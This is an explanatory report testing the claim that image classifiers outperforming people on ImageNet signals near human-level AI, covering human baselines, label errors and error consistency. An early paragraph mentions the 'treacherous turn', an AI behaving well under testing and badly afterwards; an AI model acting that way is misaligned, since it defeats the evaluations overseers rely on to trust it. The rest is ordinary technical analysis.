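# Comparing Neural Networks with Human Error and Speed as an Argument for Human-Level AI

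## The argument and the terms it uses

Forecasts of when artificial intelligence will match people often rest on comparing a machine with a person at some task, such as vision. An artificial neural network is a program made of many simple units with adjustable connections between them, loosely patterned on nerve cells. Since about 2015, some writers have argued that these networks sort photographs into categories with fewer mistakes than people, do so faster and with fewer units, and resemble the part of the brain that does the same job. They infer from this that human-level AI, meaning AI that can do about the full range of cognitive tasks that people can, is near.

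Much of this reasoning appears in a November 2015 discussion on LessWrong, a web forum with a long-standing interest in the risks of AI. The discussion was not about forecasting. It took place under Sotala (2015), *New essay summarizing some of my latest thoughts on AI safety*, which linked to an essay. A commenter brought up an image classifier that had labelled a leopard-print sofa a leopard. The commenter thought the case lent some weight to the idea of a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well during testing and badly afterwards, because the classifier had seemed to perform well and then failed in unusual cases.

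The sofa came from Khurshudov (2015), in *Suddenly, a leopard print sofa appears…*. Khurshudov had noticed that jaguars, leopards and cheetahs have different patterns of spots, and suspected that a network could tell the three cats apart by their coats alone, with no information about jaws, paws or the shape of the body. To check, Khurshudov gave a plain picture of the sofa to a ready-trained network called CaffeNet, and then tried online services from Clarifai, Wolfram, Microsoft and Google. By Khurshudov's account the sofa defeated all of them, though in some of the tests it was lying on its side. (The LessWrong commenter put the mistake down to Google Photos, which is a loose summary.)

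Another commenter denied that anything had broken down, because the network had learned to do well across its whole set of training images while using very little computation on each. Even at their fastest, the commenter said, people need about 100 milliseconds to recognise something, and at that speed they are considerably less accurate than modern networks, which take less time and use around 1,000 times fewer neurons and synapses (the connections between neurons). The commenter thought that hurried people probably make mistakes like the sofa too, that they make more mistakes in total even if they don't make that one, and that it is hardly surprising they improve with more time and far more brain.

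A sceptic replied by asking whether the defender knew of a study showing that people in a hurry do worse on objects from outside the network's usual test images. The sceptic said that the classifier was plainly wrong where a person would find the answer obvious, and that answering quickly was not "a very strong defense". Someone else remarked that a leopard-print sofa isn't an edge case for a human.

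The defender then narrowed the claim, saying that current networks are comparable only to the first, rapid stage of human vision, and that a fair test has to limit people to that stage. Even then, a network will make some mistakes that a person would not, and people are presumably still better at basic recognition, while networks are better when there are many categories to choose from. This position is reasonable, but much weaker than the original one. It works as a reply to the charge that the network is badly made, since nobody should expect a brief computation to match a long one. It is little help in deciding whether to rely on the classifier, because its wrong answers are still wrong even if they took little computation.

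### What the network computes

The systems under discussion were convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which apply small filters across an image in successive layers. Lindsay (2020) describes the steps in *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System*. The image enters as a grid of numbers, with separate values for red, green and blue. A filter is a much smaller grid of weights. The network lays the filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the number beneath it, adds up the products and replaces any negative total with zero. It repeats this at every other position. The result is a "feature map", with high values wherever the image contains the pattern that the filter fits, such as an edge at a certain angle. Each layer has many filters, so it produces many maps.

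The network then pools each map, keeping only the largest value in each small section. This shrinks the map and makes the exact position of the pattern matter less. Later layers apply new filters to these smaller maps, so their units respond to larger areas of the image and to more complicated patterns. The final layer has one unit for each category, and the unit with the highest value gives the label. The network learns its filters in training rather than having them written by hand. It processes images with known labels, and an algorithm called backpropagation calculates how to change each weight to reduce the error.

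Khurshudov's explanation of the sofa follows from this design. A leopard's outline varies from photo to photo. Sometimes the face and four paws are visible, and sometimes only the back and tail. Adding up spots from all over the image works for every pose, so the network can recognize a leopard without using the animal's structure, but the same method makes it classify a spotted sofa as a cat.

The usual test for such networks was ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. In the standard version, a system assigns each image to one of 1,000 categories. Researchers often report the top-5 error, which is the share of images whose correct label is not among the system's five guesses. A picture of a leopard therefore counts as correct if "leopard" is among the five, even if the network ranks "jaguar" and "cheetah" higher. Most people quote 5.1% as the human baseline,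 the score a machine has to beat. The defender of the sofa classifier also complained that this measure treats all errors equally, so that taking a dog for a cat counts the same as confusing two closely related kinds of dog.

### What the visual cortex does

Some of the resemblance between CNNs and the brain is deliberate. In the mid-twentieth century, the physiologists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found two main types of cell in the primary visual cortex, or V1, of cats. Simple cells respond most to a light or dark bar at one angle in one place. Complex cells also prefer one angle, but respond to the bar in several neighbouring places, probably because each combines signals from several simple cells. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima built the Neocognitron, a computer model with alternating layers of units based on the two cell types. The filters and pooling in modern CNNs descend from this model.

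V1 is the first stage of the ventral stream, the chain of visual areas that supports object recognition and runs through V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal (IT) cortex. Cadieu, Hong and colleagues (2014) explain in *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex* that the responses of IT neurons depend on what an object is, despite changes in its position, size, angle and background. So a simple weighted sum of IT responses is often enough to tell one category from another.

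A standard CNN works in a single feedforward pass, from input to output with no signals sent back. The brain has many recurrent connections, through which later or neighbouring stages send signals back, so its answer can improve with time. R&D World reported that ten times as many connections run from IT cortex back to the rest of the visual system as run forward to it. This is why the defender insisted on rapid presentation, in which an experimenter flashes an image for about a tenth of a second and the person has to name its category immediately, without looking again or reasoning about it. Lindsay recommends brief presentation for the same purpose, together with backward masking, in which a second image follows immediately and cuts short the processing of the first.

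It is less certain than the defender suggested that the method strictly confines people to one forward sweep. *How plausible is a subcortical account of rapid visual recognition?* describes the feedforward account as a proposal that several researchers made to explain how people can respond so fast. The account fits plain views of an object best. According to *Beyond core object recognition*, the brain mostly solves those within about the first 100 milliseconds, but partly hidden objects are harder and may require recurrence.

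### From the sofa to a forecast

Earlier in 2015, Jacob Cannell had used the same kind of evidence for a far larger claim. In *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, Cannell (2015) argues that the genome provides a general learning mechanism, a reward system, a rough layout and a small library of simple circuits, and that the brain learns everything else. The opposite view, evolved modularity, holds that evolution supplied the mind with many specialised innate programs for tasks such as recognising faces and choosing mates.

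The main biological evidence is that one piece of cortex can take over the work of another. When researchers rewired newborn ferrets so that signals from the eye reached the auditory cortex, it developed the edge-detecting features typical of visual cortex. The ferrets could see with it, though less well than with normal visual cortex. Some blind people navigate by listening to the echoes of clicks, and brain scans show that they use "visual" cortex to do it.

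Cannell cites artificial networks as indirect support. By 2015 deep learning, the training of many-layered networks, dominated the leading tests in vision and speech recognition and had spread to Atari video games, all with simple learning rules and a lot of computing power. Cannell took this as proof that general learning with little built-in knowledge is a path to artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly what this report calls human-level AI), and "perhaps the only viable path". Cannell added that the representations inside some networks resemble those in the corresponding regions of cortex. If the brain is a general learner, and artificial general learners are coming to resemble parts of it, then the remaining difference is mostly size.

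Cannell therefore expected AGI at around the time when people could build and train networks with the brain's computing power, measured very roughly by counting neurons and synapses. The essay puts the brain at about 100 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, and the largest network that a single graphics processor could then train at about 10 million neurons and 10 billion synapses. Both ratios are 10,000, so by this measure about 10,000 processors would equal a brain. Cannell thought the goal could soon be within reach of a large organisation and that AGI "could be surprisingly close". One reader called the essay the best case for near AI they had read. In 2022, Cannell published a forecast based on accumulated computing power.

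Other readers were unpersuaded. One pointed out that specialised regions sit in much the same places in different people, and even in different species, which is odd if experience determines what each piece of cortex does. Cannell answered that the wiring could explain the locations, with V1 becoming visual because it is nearest to the visual input. The same critic doubted that deep learning was good evidence about how brains work, because CNNs reuse the same filter across the whole image and neurons don't. CNNs also needed a dataset the size of ImageNet to get good results, whereas people learn from much less. The critic added that whenever an AI technique became fashionable, somebody declared that it was how the brain works.

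### The four premises

Neither Cannell nor the commenters set the argument out in steps. Put in order, it runs as follows.

1. Accuracy: networks make fewer errors than people on a task that is natural to people.
2. Economy: they do it faster and with fewer units.
3. Likeness: they compute what the matching brain region computes.
4. Coverage: that task is representative of the rest of what the brain does.

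Therefore human-level AI is near.

The defender of the sofa classifier relied mainly on accuracy and economy, and used likeness to argue which comparison was fair. A forecast of human-level AI needs all four. A pocket calculator makes fewer arithmetic mistakes than a person, works faster and has far fewer parts, yet nobody infers from this that human-level AI is near. Vision is supposed to be different because the network does the job the way the brain does, and because the job is a fair sample of the brain's work.

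For the comparison of accuracy to support the argument, people and networks must have faced the same images under the same rules, with comparable preparation. The task must also come naturally to people, and the LessWrong exchange gives a reason to doubt that it does. The defender said that networks do better when there are many categories, but that people probably do better at basic recognition. Most people can easily tell a leopard from a sofa but find it hard to tell a leopard from a jaguar, and Khurshudov admits to having no idea how to do it. A network that beats people only on the finer distinctions is better at a task closer to a zoologist's job than to ordinary seeing.

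An error rate is also an average over one set of images. Khurshudov imagines a set of ninety-nine pictures of leopards and one of a sofa, on which a program that always answers "leopard" has an error rate of 1%. So the premise holds only if the network keeps its advantage under distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a system was trained on and those it receives later.

Speed can mean latency, the time from one input to its answer, or throughput, the number of inputs answered per second. A comparison between a person and a network has to use the same measure for both, and both have to do the same amount of work. If the person takes in the whole scene while the network only chooses a label, the network takes less time partly because it does less work.

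Counting units is also difficult. The defender gave a ratio of 1,000 without saying which network or how much of the brain it covered, and the ratio depends heavily on both. Cannell estimates that V1 alone has 200 million neurons. A network of 10 million units is 20 times smaller than that, and 10,000 times smaller than the whole brain. Connections are even harder to count because a CNN uses each weight many times. A three-by-three filter passing over a single-colour image of 224 by 224 pixels stores nine weights but performs about 450,000 multiplications, so it could be counted as having either nine synapses or about 450,000.

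Researchers partly avoid the problem by counting arithmetic operations. Computing power is measured in FLOP/s, or floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) per second. With the additions included, that one filter needs about 900,000 operations per image, or 27 million FLOP/s at thirty images a second. The count is exact for a network, but neurons don't do floating-point arithmetic. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, cautioned in a report on the brain's computing power that "the FLOP/s equivalent to the brain" requires clarification.

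**Likeness.** Engineers built filters, pooling and a stack of layers into CNNs, so finding those features there doesn't show that CNNs work like the visual system. Lindsay's standard is that a network should also match the visual system in ways that nobody designed. In the exchange, the defender said that CNNs from 2013 already rivalled IT cortex, which fits the study by Cadieu and colleagues. They compared representations by testing how well an object's category could be read from the network's units and from recordings of monkeys' neurons. Two systems can do equally well on that measure while computing in different ways, and Cadieu and colleagues wrote that it was "yet to be determined" whether the networks rely on mechanisms similar to those of the primate visual system. The premise requires the computation itself to be alike, including on images outside the experiment.

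Almost all the distance between a good image classifier and a forecast of human-level AI is in **coverage**, meaning how much of what people can do the comparison tests. Cadieu and colleagues studied what they call core visual object recognition, which means recognising an object within a single glance, without eye movements, shifts of attention or help from context. They describe it as a subproblem of vision, which is itself only part of what people do.

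The best support for the premise is cortical uniformity, the hypothesis that the cortex repeats more or less the same circuitry throughout. If the regions for language and planning use the same learning mechanism as the regions for vision, a neural network's success at vision is evidence about all of them. The neuroscience writer Steven Byrnes accepts much of this. *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety* (2022) calls the universal learning machine an excellent starting point for thinking about the cortex and several other large structures, and evolved modularity an excellent starting point for the hypothalamus and brainstem, which Byrnes believes compute most of the brain's innate drives.

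Even if the cortex is uniform, that would not be enough to support the argument on Cannell's own account of the brain. Cannell describes the cortex as a set of general-purpose processors controlled by the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain that select the next action or mental step, and calls action selection the core problem of intelligence. An image classifier doesn't select actions, so a network could match the ventral stream perfectly without solving that problem.

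Even if all four premises are true, concluding that human-level AI is "near" requires assumptions about how fast computing power will grow and how much of it researchers will use on designs that fail. In 2015, one of Cannell's readers calculated that a brain's worth of synapses would require about 15,000 graphics processors. The reader then asked how much more to allow for trial and error before the first AGI, and suggested ten or a hundred times as much.

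## How the human error rate on ImageNet was measured

The human baseline of 5.1% is the error rate of one person, Andrej Karpathy, a computer scientist in the Stanford lab that ran the annual ImageNet contest. In late August 2014, he wanted to know how a person would compare with that year's winner, a CNN from Google called GoogLeNet, which had a top-5 error of 6.7% on the contest's 100,000 test images. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014), the organisers' history of the contest, reports the result. Karpathy described the experience in a blog post, *What I learned from competing against a ConvNet on ImageNet* (2014).

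### One annotator's score

Karpathy built a web page that showed one test image beside a list of all 1,000 categories. The list grouped similar categories, such as motor vehicles, and showed thirteen example photographs from the training set for each category. The person labeling the image could scroll or search by text, and then clicked on five categories, the same number of guesses the networks got.

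The first plan was to hire workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and the second was to pay undergraduates. But even lab members who had worked on ImageNet for some time found the task extremely hard. Karpathy then used GoogLeNet's predictions to cut the list of categories to about 100, and people still had error rates of up to 13% to 15%. In the end Karpathy labelled the images alone, practising on 500 and then labelling 1,500 test images at about one a minute. Some took a moment, while a difficult dog or monkey could take several minutes.

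On those 1,500 images, Karpathy's error was 5.1% and GoogLeNet's was 6.8%. A second annotator, who practised on only 100 images and labelled 258, had an error of 12.0%, against 5.8% for GoogLeNet on the same images. According to Russakovsky and colleagues, nearly half of the second annotator's errors came from failing to consider the right category. GoogLeNet therefore did better than the second annotator but worse than Karpathy, whose 5.1% is the human baseline usually quoted.

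Karpathy made about 76 errors, most of which had little to do with eyesight. Twenty-eight were confusions between similar kinds of dogs, monkeys, snakes, birds or other animals (ImageNet has more than a hundred breeds of dog). Another eighteen happened because Karpathy had forgotten, or never noticed, that the right category was on the list. Twelve involved pictures of several objects with little sign of which one the label referred to. Four happened because the example photographs showed too little variety. If all thirteen pictures of a Kelpie, an Australian sheepdog, show a black coat, an annotator may wrongly rule out a brown one. GoogLeNet tended to make different errors, such as failing to recognize small or thin objects.

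Without the errors from confusing animals and forgetting categories, Karpathy's error rate would have been 2.0%. In a note added in February 2015, Karpathy guessed that a group of very dedicated experts might reach 3%, with about 2% as an optimistic limit. "Human accuracy is not a point", Karpathy wrote, but lies on a curve along which errors fall as effort and expertise increase.

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) gives results for the untrained end of that curve. AI Impacts, a group that studies the pace of AI progress, had five people try the task on Karpathy's web page. They got between 74% and 89% of images right, with a median of 81%, or a 19% error rate. They were staff and friends rather than a random sample, and with no time limit, each spent as long as they had patience for. Five people are too few to establish a typical score, but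 even the best of them made twice as many errors as Karpathy.

### Sampling error and the claims of 2015

A score on 1,500 images depends partly on which images were drawn. For an error rate p on n images, the standard error is the square root of p(1 − p)/n. With p = 0.051 and n = 1,500, that is 0.0057, or 0.57 percentage points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side, from about 4.0% to 6.2%. It covers only how Karpathy might have scored on other images from the same collection. It doesn't cover differences between people, which are much larger. The second annotator's interval, from about 8% to 16%, doesn't overlap Karpathy's.

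Russakovsky and colleagues compared Karpathy with GoogLeNet as if the two had labelled separate samples, and got a one-sided p-value of 0.022. This means that if the two were equally accurate, Karpathy would get a lead this large by luck about 2% of the time. Since both labelled the same images, it is better to compare them only on the images that just one of them got right. The published totals imply that Karpathy alone was right on 72 images and GoogLeNet alone on 46. If the two were equally accurate, a split this favourable to Karpathy would occur about 1% of the time. It is therefore fairly safe to say that in 2014 this one trained person was better than the best network.

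Karpathy's lead lasted about five months. By mid-February 2015, a Microsoft team had reported a test error of 4.94%, in a paper with "Surpassing Human-Level Performance" in its title, and a Google team had reported 4.82%. The networks were tested on 100,000 images, so their scores had a standard error below 0.1 percentage points, but the human score was much less precise. Microsoft's result was 0.16 points better than Karpathy's, less than a third of the human standard error, and Google's was 0.28 points better, about half of it. These differences were too small to show whether the networks were better than Karpathy, let alone better than people in general.

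AI Impacts dates the crossing to a slightly later system, Microsoft's residual network (ResNet). Its error of 4.49% on the validation set (the labelled images that researchers use for testing outside the contest) is still inside Karpathy's interval. But the combination of residual networks that won the 2015 contest had a test error of 3.57%, which is 2.7 standard errors below 5.1%, so sampling error is a poor explanation for the gap. The claim to have beaten Karpathy was slightly premature, but it became true within the year.

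### Problems with the labels

Testing people on more images would have given a more precise human score, but the score would still have measured only agreement with ImageNet's labels. To collect pictures of Border terriers, for example, the people who built ImageNet searched the web for that name and asked Mechanical Turk workers to answer yes or no to whether each result showed one. The contest instead required people and networks to choose among 1,000 categories, a task that Tsipras and colleagues (2020), in *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, judged infeasible for untrained annotators.

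Every ImageNet image has a single label, even when it shows several things. *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs et al., 2020) gives the example of a picture with a groom, a suit, a bow tie and a gown in the foreground, which is labeled "picket fence" because there is one in the background. Allowing five guesses per image reduces this problem, but a person can still miss the label.

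Some labels are wrong, and estimates of how many vary widely. Russakovsky and colleagues found about 5 wrong labels in the 1,500 test images, or 0.3%, while reviewing the errors that Karpathy and GoogLeNet had made. They could therefore have missed a wrong label if both Karpathy and GoogLeNet had included it in their guesses. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller first estimated 6% by having people check images that an algorithm had flagged as suspicious. Their estimate rose to nearly 20% when experts also checked a sample of unflagged images and found that about 16% of those were mislabelled.

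Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) found evidence in *Are we done with ImageNet?* that bad labels hurt people and networks unequally, which makes them a bigger problem for the comparison. They first relabeled the 50,000 validation images. Six networks supplied candidate labels, and where all six agreed with the original label, Beyer and colleagues kept it. For each of the remaining 24,889 images, five crowd workers saw up to eight candidates at a time and said which were present. A statistical model then combined their answers, giving more weight to reliable workers. This produced 57,553 labels for 46,837 images and left the other 3,163 with no valid label.

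They then looked at how networks behave when several answers are right. Most pictures labelled "desktop computer" also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, each of which has its own category. A guesser that knew all the valid labels and picked one at random would match the original label 30% of the time. Two of the best networks matched it 71% of the time. They had evidently learned from the training images which of the objects ImageNet's procedure tends to name. A person with thirteen example pictures has little chance of learning that, and it isn't a matter of seeing better. (The advantage is smaller under top-5 scoring, where a person can name the monitor and the keyboard as well.)

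Beyer and colleagues also found that progress looked slower on the new labels. A one-point gain in accuracy on the old labels corresponded to a gain of about 0.86 points on the new ones among the less accurate half of the networks they tested, but only 0.51 among the more accurate half. Still, measured against the new labels, several of these networks were already more accurate than the original labels.

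### Retesting people and networks

Shankar and colleagues spent a year on a comparison meant to avoid these problems. Three of them first reviewed 182,597 answers that 72 networks had given on 40,683 images, marking each right or wrong. An image could now have several right answers, and 18.2% of the ImageNet images did. People and networks each got one guess per image instead of five, because five guesses make some distinctions trivial. ImageNet contains exactly five kinds of turtle, for example, so anyone who sees a turtle can name them all. The single guess counted as correct if it matched any of the image's valid labels.

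Five of the researchers then trained as labellers. They practised on the animals they found hardest, got advice from a dog-show judge with twenty years' experience, and wrote a guide with entries for 431 categories. They also had 100 example photographs per category instead of thirteen. The three who had reviewed the networks' answers had seen the test images, so they did not look at them for six months. The other two had never seen them. Each person labelled 2,000 images, half from ImageNet and half from ImageNetV2, a newer set that four of the study's six authors had collected earlier by closely following the original procedure. The median time was 26 seconds per image and 36 hours in total.

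On the ImageNet images, the five people scored 91.9%, 94.7%, 95.7%, 96.2% and 97.3%. The best network, which had also trained on a billion Instagram pictures, scored 95.5%. The difference between the network and the best person was narrowly statistically significant (p = 0.037). The two people who hadn't seen the test images before both scored higher than the network, so memory can't explain the result. On ImageNetV2, each person scored within one percentage point of their ImageNet score, while the best network fell to 89.6%.

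The claims of 2015 look weaker by this measure. Shankar and colleagues write that their five labellers were 3 to 9 points better than the networks of early 2015. ResNet-50, a residual network from later that year, scored 84.2%, well below the weakest of the five people. Some of the difference from the earlier claims is due to preparation, since these people had studied harder than Karpathy and had more examples to consult. The scoring rule also mattered, as the typical network's accuracy dropped by 7.4 points when it was, instead of five guesses against one label, allowed one guess against all the valid labels.

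The people also did much better on objects than on animals. On ImageNet's 590 object categories, even the person with the lowest overall score got 97.0%, while the best network as of 2020 got 95.0%. Recognizing objects is closer to everyday vision than telling dog breeds apart.

Two years later the networks had caught up. Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022), in *When does dough become a bagel?*, examined ViT-3B, a network with three billion adjustable weights. It had made 676 apparent mistakes on 20,000 images with multiple labels, and a panel of five researchers reviewed them all. One image showed an unbaked bagel, which was labelled "dough" and which the network had classified as "bagel". In another, the network had classified a yellow car as a taxi. The panel recognised a bridge in the background, looked up that city's taxis and decided that the network was right. The panel found that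 298 of the 676 answers were correct, unclear or marked wrong because of a faulty label, which left 378 real mistakes.

The panel called about 40% of the real mistakes major, meaning that a person who understood the categories would find them obviously wrong. These major mistakes affected 155 of the 20,000 images, or about 0.8%.

Vasudevan and colleagues then compared two networks with the best person from the 2020 study, on the same 1,000 ImageNet images and with updated labels. The person scored 97.4%, ViT-3B scored 97.8%, and Greedy Soups scored 98.6%. ViT-3B's lead of four images is too small to distinguish from chance. Greedy Soups led by twelve images, or about two standard errors, which is some evidence that it was more accurate than the person. The panel had re-examined only images that the networks got wrong, which may have biased the result slightly in the networks' favour.

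The case for the networks is much stronger against the other four people. Greedy Soups scored 2.4 to 6.7 points higher than they had in 2020, a gap of more than three standard errors in every case. The new labels would have to change their scores a great deal to close that gap, and they changed the best person's score by only 0.1 points. So the accuracy premise is true if it means that by 2022 the best networks sorted pictures into ImageNet's categories more accurately than most people who had trained for weeks to do it. Greedy Soups' advantage over the best person came entirely from plants and animals, where it scored 98.4% and the person scored 95.4%. The person was still ahead on objects, 99.0% to 98.8%, a difference of about one image.

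### Newer labels and newer models

Researchers are still correcting ImageNet. For *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) trained seven annotators to relabel the whole validation set. The annotators worked through groups of related categories, with suggestions from several models beside each image, and repeatedly revised the definitions as new problems came up. The paper reports that about 12% of the original labels are wrong, 33.3% of the images need more than one label, and 3.8% show nothing from any of the 1,000 categories.

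Under the new labels, EVA-02, a network trained specifically on ImageNet, gets 91.4% right with a single guess, almost exactly what it got under the old ones. GPT-5.4, a general-purpose OpenAI model that takes in both text and images, rises from 72.5% to 77.6%. GPT-5.4 does better than EVA-02 on images that show one object and originally had the wrong label, getting 46.1% right compared with 35.6%. This fits Beyer and colleagues' finding that a network trained on ImageNet's labels learns some of their faults, which the old scoring counted as correct.

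The low overall score for GPT-5.4 is also a reason to be cautious about the benchmark. On the old labels, it scores below the 76.0% that Vasudevan and colleagues report for ResNet-50, a 2015 design that nobody would consider closer to human-level AI. Part of the problem is how researchers pose the question. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, point out that a general-purpose model sometimes answers with a name that isn't on the list, and that earlier tests marked all such answers wrong, however close they were.

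Kisel and colleagues also had annotators reconsider difficult images on which an older OpenAI model, GPT-4o, disagreed with their new labels. In about half of these cases, the annotators adopted the model's answer or added it to their own. So by 2026, annotators were relying partly on models to set the labels used to grade models. Volkov and colleagues think people and models label images better together than either does alone.

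### Which human

When someone calls a network "superhuman" on ImageNet, the date at which it became so depends on the person they have in mind.

| Human standard | Top-5 error | Measured by | When networks did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of five untrained people | 19% | AI Impacts | 2012 |
| Annotator with 100 practice images | 12.0% | Russakovsky and colleagues | 2013 |
| Karpathy, with 500 practice images | 5.1% | Russakovsky and colleagues | 2015 |
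| Two annotators pooled | 2.4% | Russakovsky and colleagues | After 2015 |

The pooled score comes from 204 images that both annotators labelled, and counts an image as correct if either of them got it right. GoogLeNet's error on those images was 4.9%. The pooled score favours the humans, because two people with five guesses each have up to ten guesses. It also rests on only five missed images. Still, the two annotators mostly erred on different images, so a group who could confer would probably do better than any one of its members.

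None of these people were typical. Karpathy worked in the lab that ran the contest, AI Impacts tested its own staff and friends, and Shankar and colleagues tested themselves. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) criticizes AI research for often testing whoever is easy to get, such as graduate students or collaborators. It proposes rating an AI system by where it falls in the whole distribution of human performance. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, who get the same instructions and tools as the AI.

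A sample of ordinary people is a sensible standard for most purposes, but it suits ImageNet badly. The closest to one is AI Impacts' group of five people, whom networks overtook in 2012. People who have never seen the list of categories fail largely for that reason, so beating them is weak evidence of better vision. Training removes this handicap, but the score then shows what a few people can do after weeks of studying categories such as dog breeds. Neither group gives a clean measure of ordinary vision. The trained labellers' score on objects probably comes closest, and on that measure the best person and the best network of 2022 were level.

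Researchers need to report how they tested people, whichever people they choose. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, calls for the number of participants, their qualifications, how the testers recruited them, and any differences between the tests given to people and to the model. Russakovsky and colleagues reported most of this in 2014, including the second annotator's high error rate, but other people left out these details when they quoted the 5.1%.

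Many newer benchmarks don't have a human score. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language-model benchmarks, counted 146 papers with a human baseline and 305 without. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked 101 reports on benchmarks of questions about images and found that 52 had no human baseline. Only one of the 101 mentioned a time limit for the people tested.

Kang and colleagues showed how much such details matter by giving people 960 questions about images under four sets of conditions, which varied how long the image stayed on screen and whether the question came before it. People's average accuracy ranged from 66.9% to 81.0%. Thirteen of the 20 models tested beat people under the hardest conditions, but only six did under the easiest. On one benchmark, participants averaged at most 60.6% under any of the conditions, compared with a published human score of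 98.95%, perhaps because small details were hard to make out on a fixed-size screen.

They recommend showing people the question first, letting them look for as long as they like, and giving people and models the same items, answer options and scoring. Karpathy's test met most of these conditions. Preparation is much harder to match. Karpathy had 500 practice images and thirteen examples of each category, while GoogLeNet had trained on 1.2 million labelled pictures, about 1,200 per category. But GoogLeNet had no other training data, whereas Karpathy had been looking at hammers, dogs and sofas since childhood.

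## Whether people and networks make the same mistakes

A network can match a person's score while getting different images wrong. The defender of the sofa classifier didn't think this mattered, since hurried people probably make more mistakes in total. That is a good reply for some jobs. If a photo agency wants labels for a million pictures and considers every wrong label equally bad, it should use whichever makes fewer mistakes, provided the pictures resemble those in the test.

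The reply fails when some mistakes are worse than others. Suppose a person labels 1,000 pictures of dogs and gets the breed wrong in 50. A network makes 40 mistakes, of which 38 are wrong breeds and two label a dog as a library. The network is better if all mistakes are equally bad, but the person is better if labeling a dog as a library is more than six times as bad as getting the breed wrong.

A network's overall score on ImageNet also doesn't show how well it will handle distribution shift. A network that recognises leopards by their spots can do well on ImageNet and badly on a furniture catalogue. But anyone who has seen it mistake a leopard-print sofa for a leopard can guess that leopard-print cushions and coats will cause trouble too.

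Odd mistakes are also relevant to the likeness premise, because a network that recognises objects the way people do should find the same pictures hard. In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) treat similar errors as necessary for two systems to share a strategy, but not as proof that they do.

### Measuring agreement

Two accurate observers will agree on most images by luck, simply because both are usually right. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann therefore use a measure called error consistency, which removes the agreement that chance would produce. If the observers' accuracies are p and q, and their errors are unrelated, they will both be right on a share pq of the images and both be wrong on a share (1 − p)(1 − q). The sum of these is the expected agreement. Then:

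error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If two observers are each right on 90 images out of 100, they would be expected to agree on 82% of the images by chance, 81% where both are right and 1% where both are wrong. If they actually agree on 90%, their error consistency is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.44. Each observer then makes ten mistakes, and they share five of them rather than the one expected by chance. A value of 1 means that they err on exactly the same images, 0 means that their mistakes overlap as much as chance predicts, and a negative value means that they overlap less. The measure ignores which wrong answer each observer gave.

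Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) give error consistency a more intuitive meaning in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*. Two equally accurate observers would have an error consistency of 0.44 if one copied the other's result on 44% of the images and answered independently on the rest.

They also point out that a difference in accuracy limits error consistency. If one observer is 90% accurate and the other 60%, the two must disagree on at least 30% of the images, and their error consistency can't exceed 0.29 however similar their mistakes are. If one of them makes no errors at all, the value is always zero. A low score can therefore reflect a difference in accuracy, and people tend to be closer in accuracy to one another than to a network.

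Error consistency also shows how much one observer can help by checking another. If two observers are each 90% accurate and their errors are unrelated, both will miss the same 1% of images. At an error consistency of 0.71, both will miss the same 7% or so, so the second observer catches only about a quarter of the first one's mistakes.

### People, monkeys and networks

*Large-Scale, High-Resolution Comparison of the Core Visual Object Recognition Behavior* (Rajalingham, Issa and colleagues, 2018) was the largest early comparison, and it tested monkeys as well as people. The researchers made 2,400 pictures by placing computer models of 24 objects, at random angles and sizes, on unrelated backgrounds. Viewers saw a picture for 100 milliseconds, then chose between two objects, such as a zebra and a dog. The 24 objects form 276 such pairs. The researchers collected more than a million answers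 from 1,472 people online and five macaque monkeys, who worked on tablets in their home cages and got juice for correct choices.

People, monkeys and CNNs tended to confuse the same pairs of objects. The researchers then looked at individual images, mainly a set of 240 that were each shown to people about 1,400 times. From each image's score they subtracted the average score for its object, which left how much harder or easier that image was than others of the same object. On this measure, every network they tested differed significantly from the people and the monkeys. The size, position, angle and contrast of the object didn't account for the difference, and simple changes to the networks didn't remove it.

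This result shows that a coarse comparison can mislead, because a network may misclassify pictures of dogs about as often as people do but make its mistakes on different pictures.

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann reached a similar conclusion with images designed to distinguish between strategies. Each "cue conflict" picture shows an object with its own outline but the surface texture of something else. Ten people saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose from 16 everyday categories, such as car, dog and chair. On 1,280 of these pictures, the average error consistency between two people was 0.331. It was 0.068 between people and ResNet-50, a residual network from 2015, and 0.080 between people and AlexNet, a network from 2012.

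The networks agreed with one another far more than people did. ResNet-50 had an error consistency of 0.711 with CORnet-S, a recurrent network that its designers modelled on the visual cortex. CORnet-S agreed with people no better than ResNet-50 did. Networks with better ImageNet scores made more human-like errors on black silhouettes, but slightly less human-like errors on ordinary photographs. The scores made no difference on line drawings or cue conflict pictures.

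Some of the difference between people's mistakes and networks' mistakes must come from unequal accuracy. On silhouettes, for instance, people averaged 75% and CNNs 54%. But on the cue conflict pictures, the networks agreed with people little more than would be expected by chance, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that CNNs and human vision do the same thing.

### Larger models and distorted images

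In 2018, Geirhos, Temme and colleagues compared people and networks on twelve kinds of degraded image. Some were everyday problems such as blur, low contrast, missing colour and rotation. Others were more artificial, such as random noise, swapped colours, and "eidolon" distortions, which scramble a picture's local detail. People were far more accurate than the networks of the time. But the experiment couldn't show whether the two made the same errors, because different people had seen different images.

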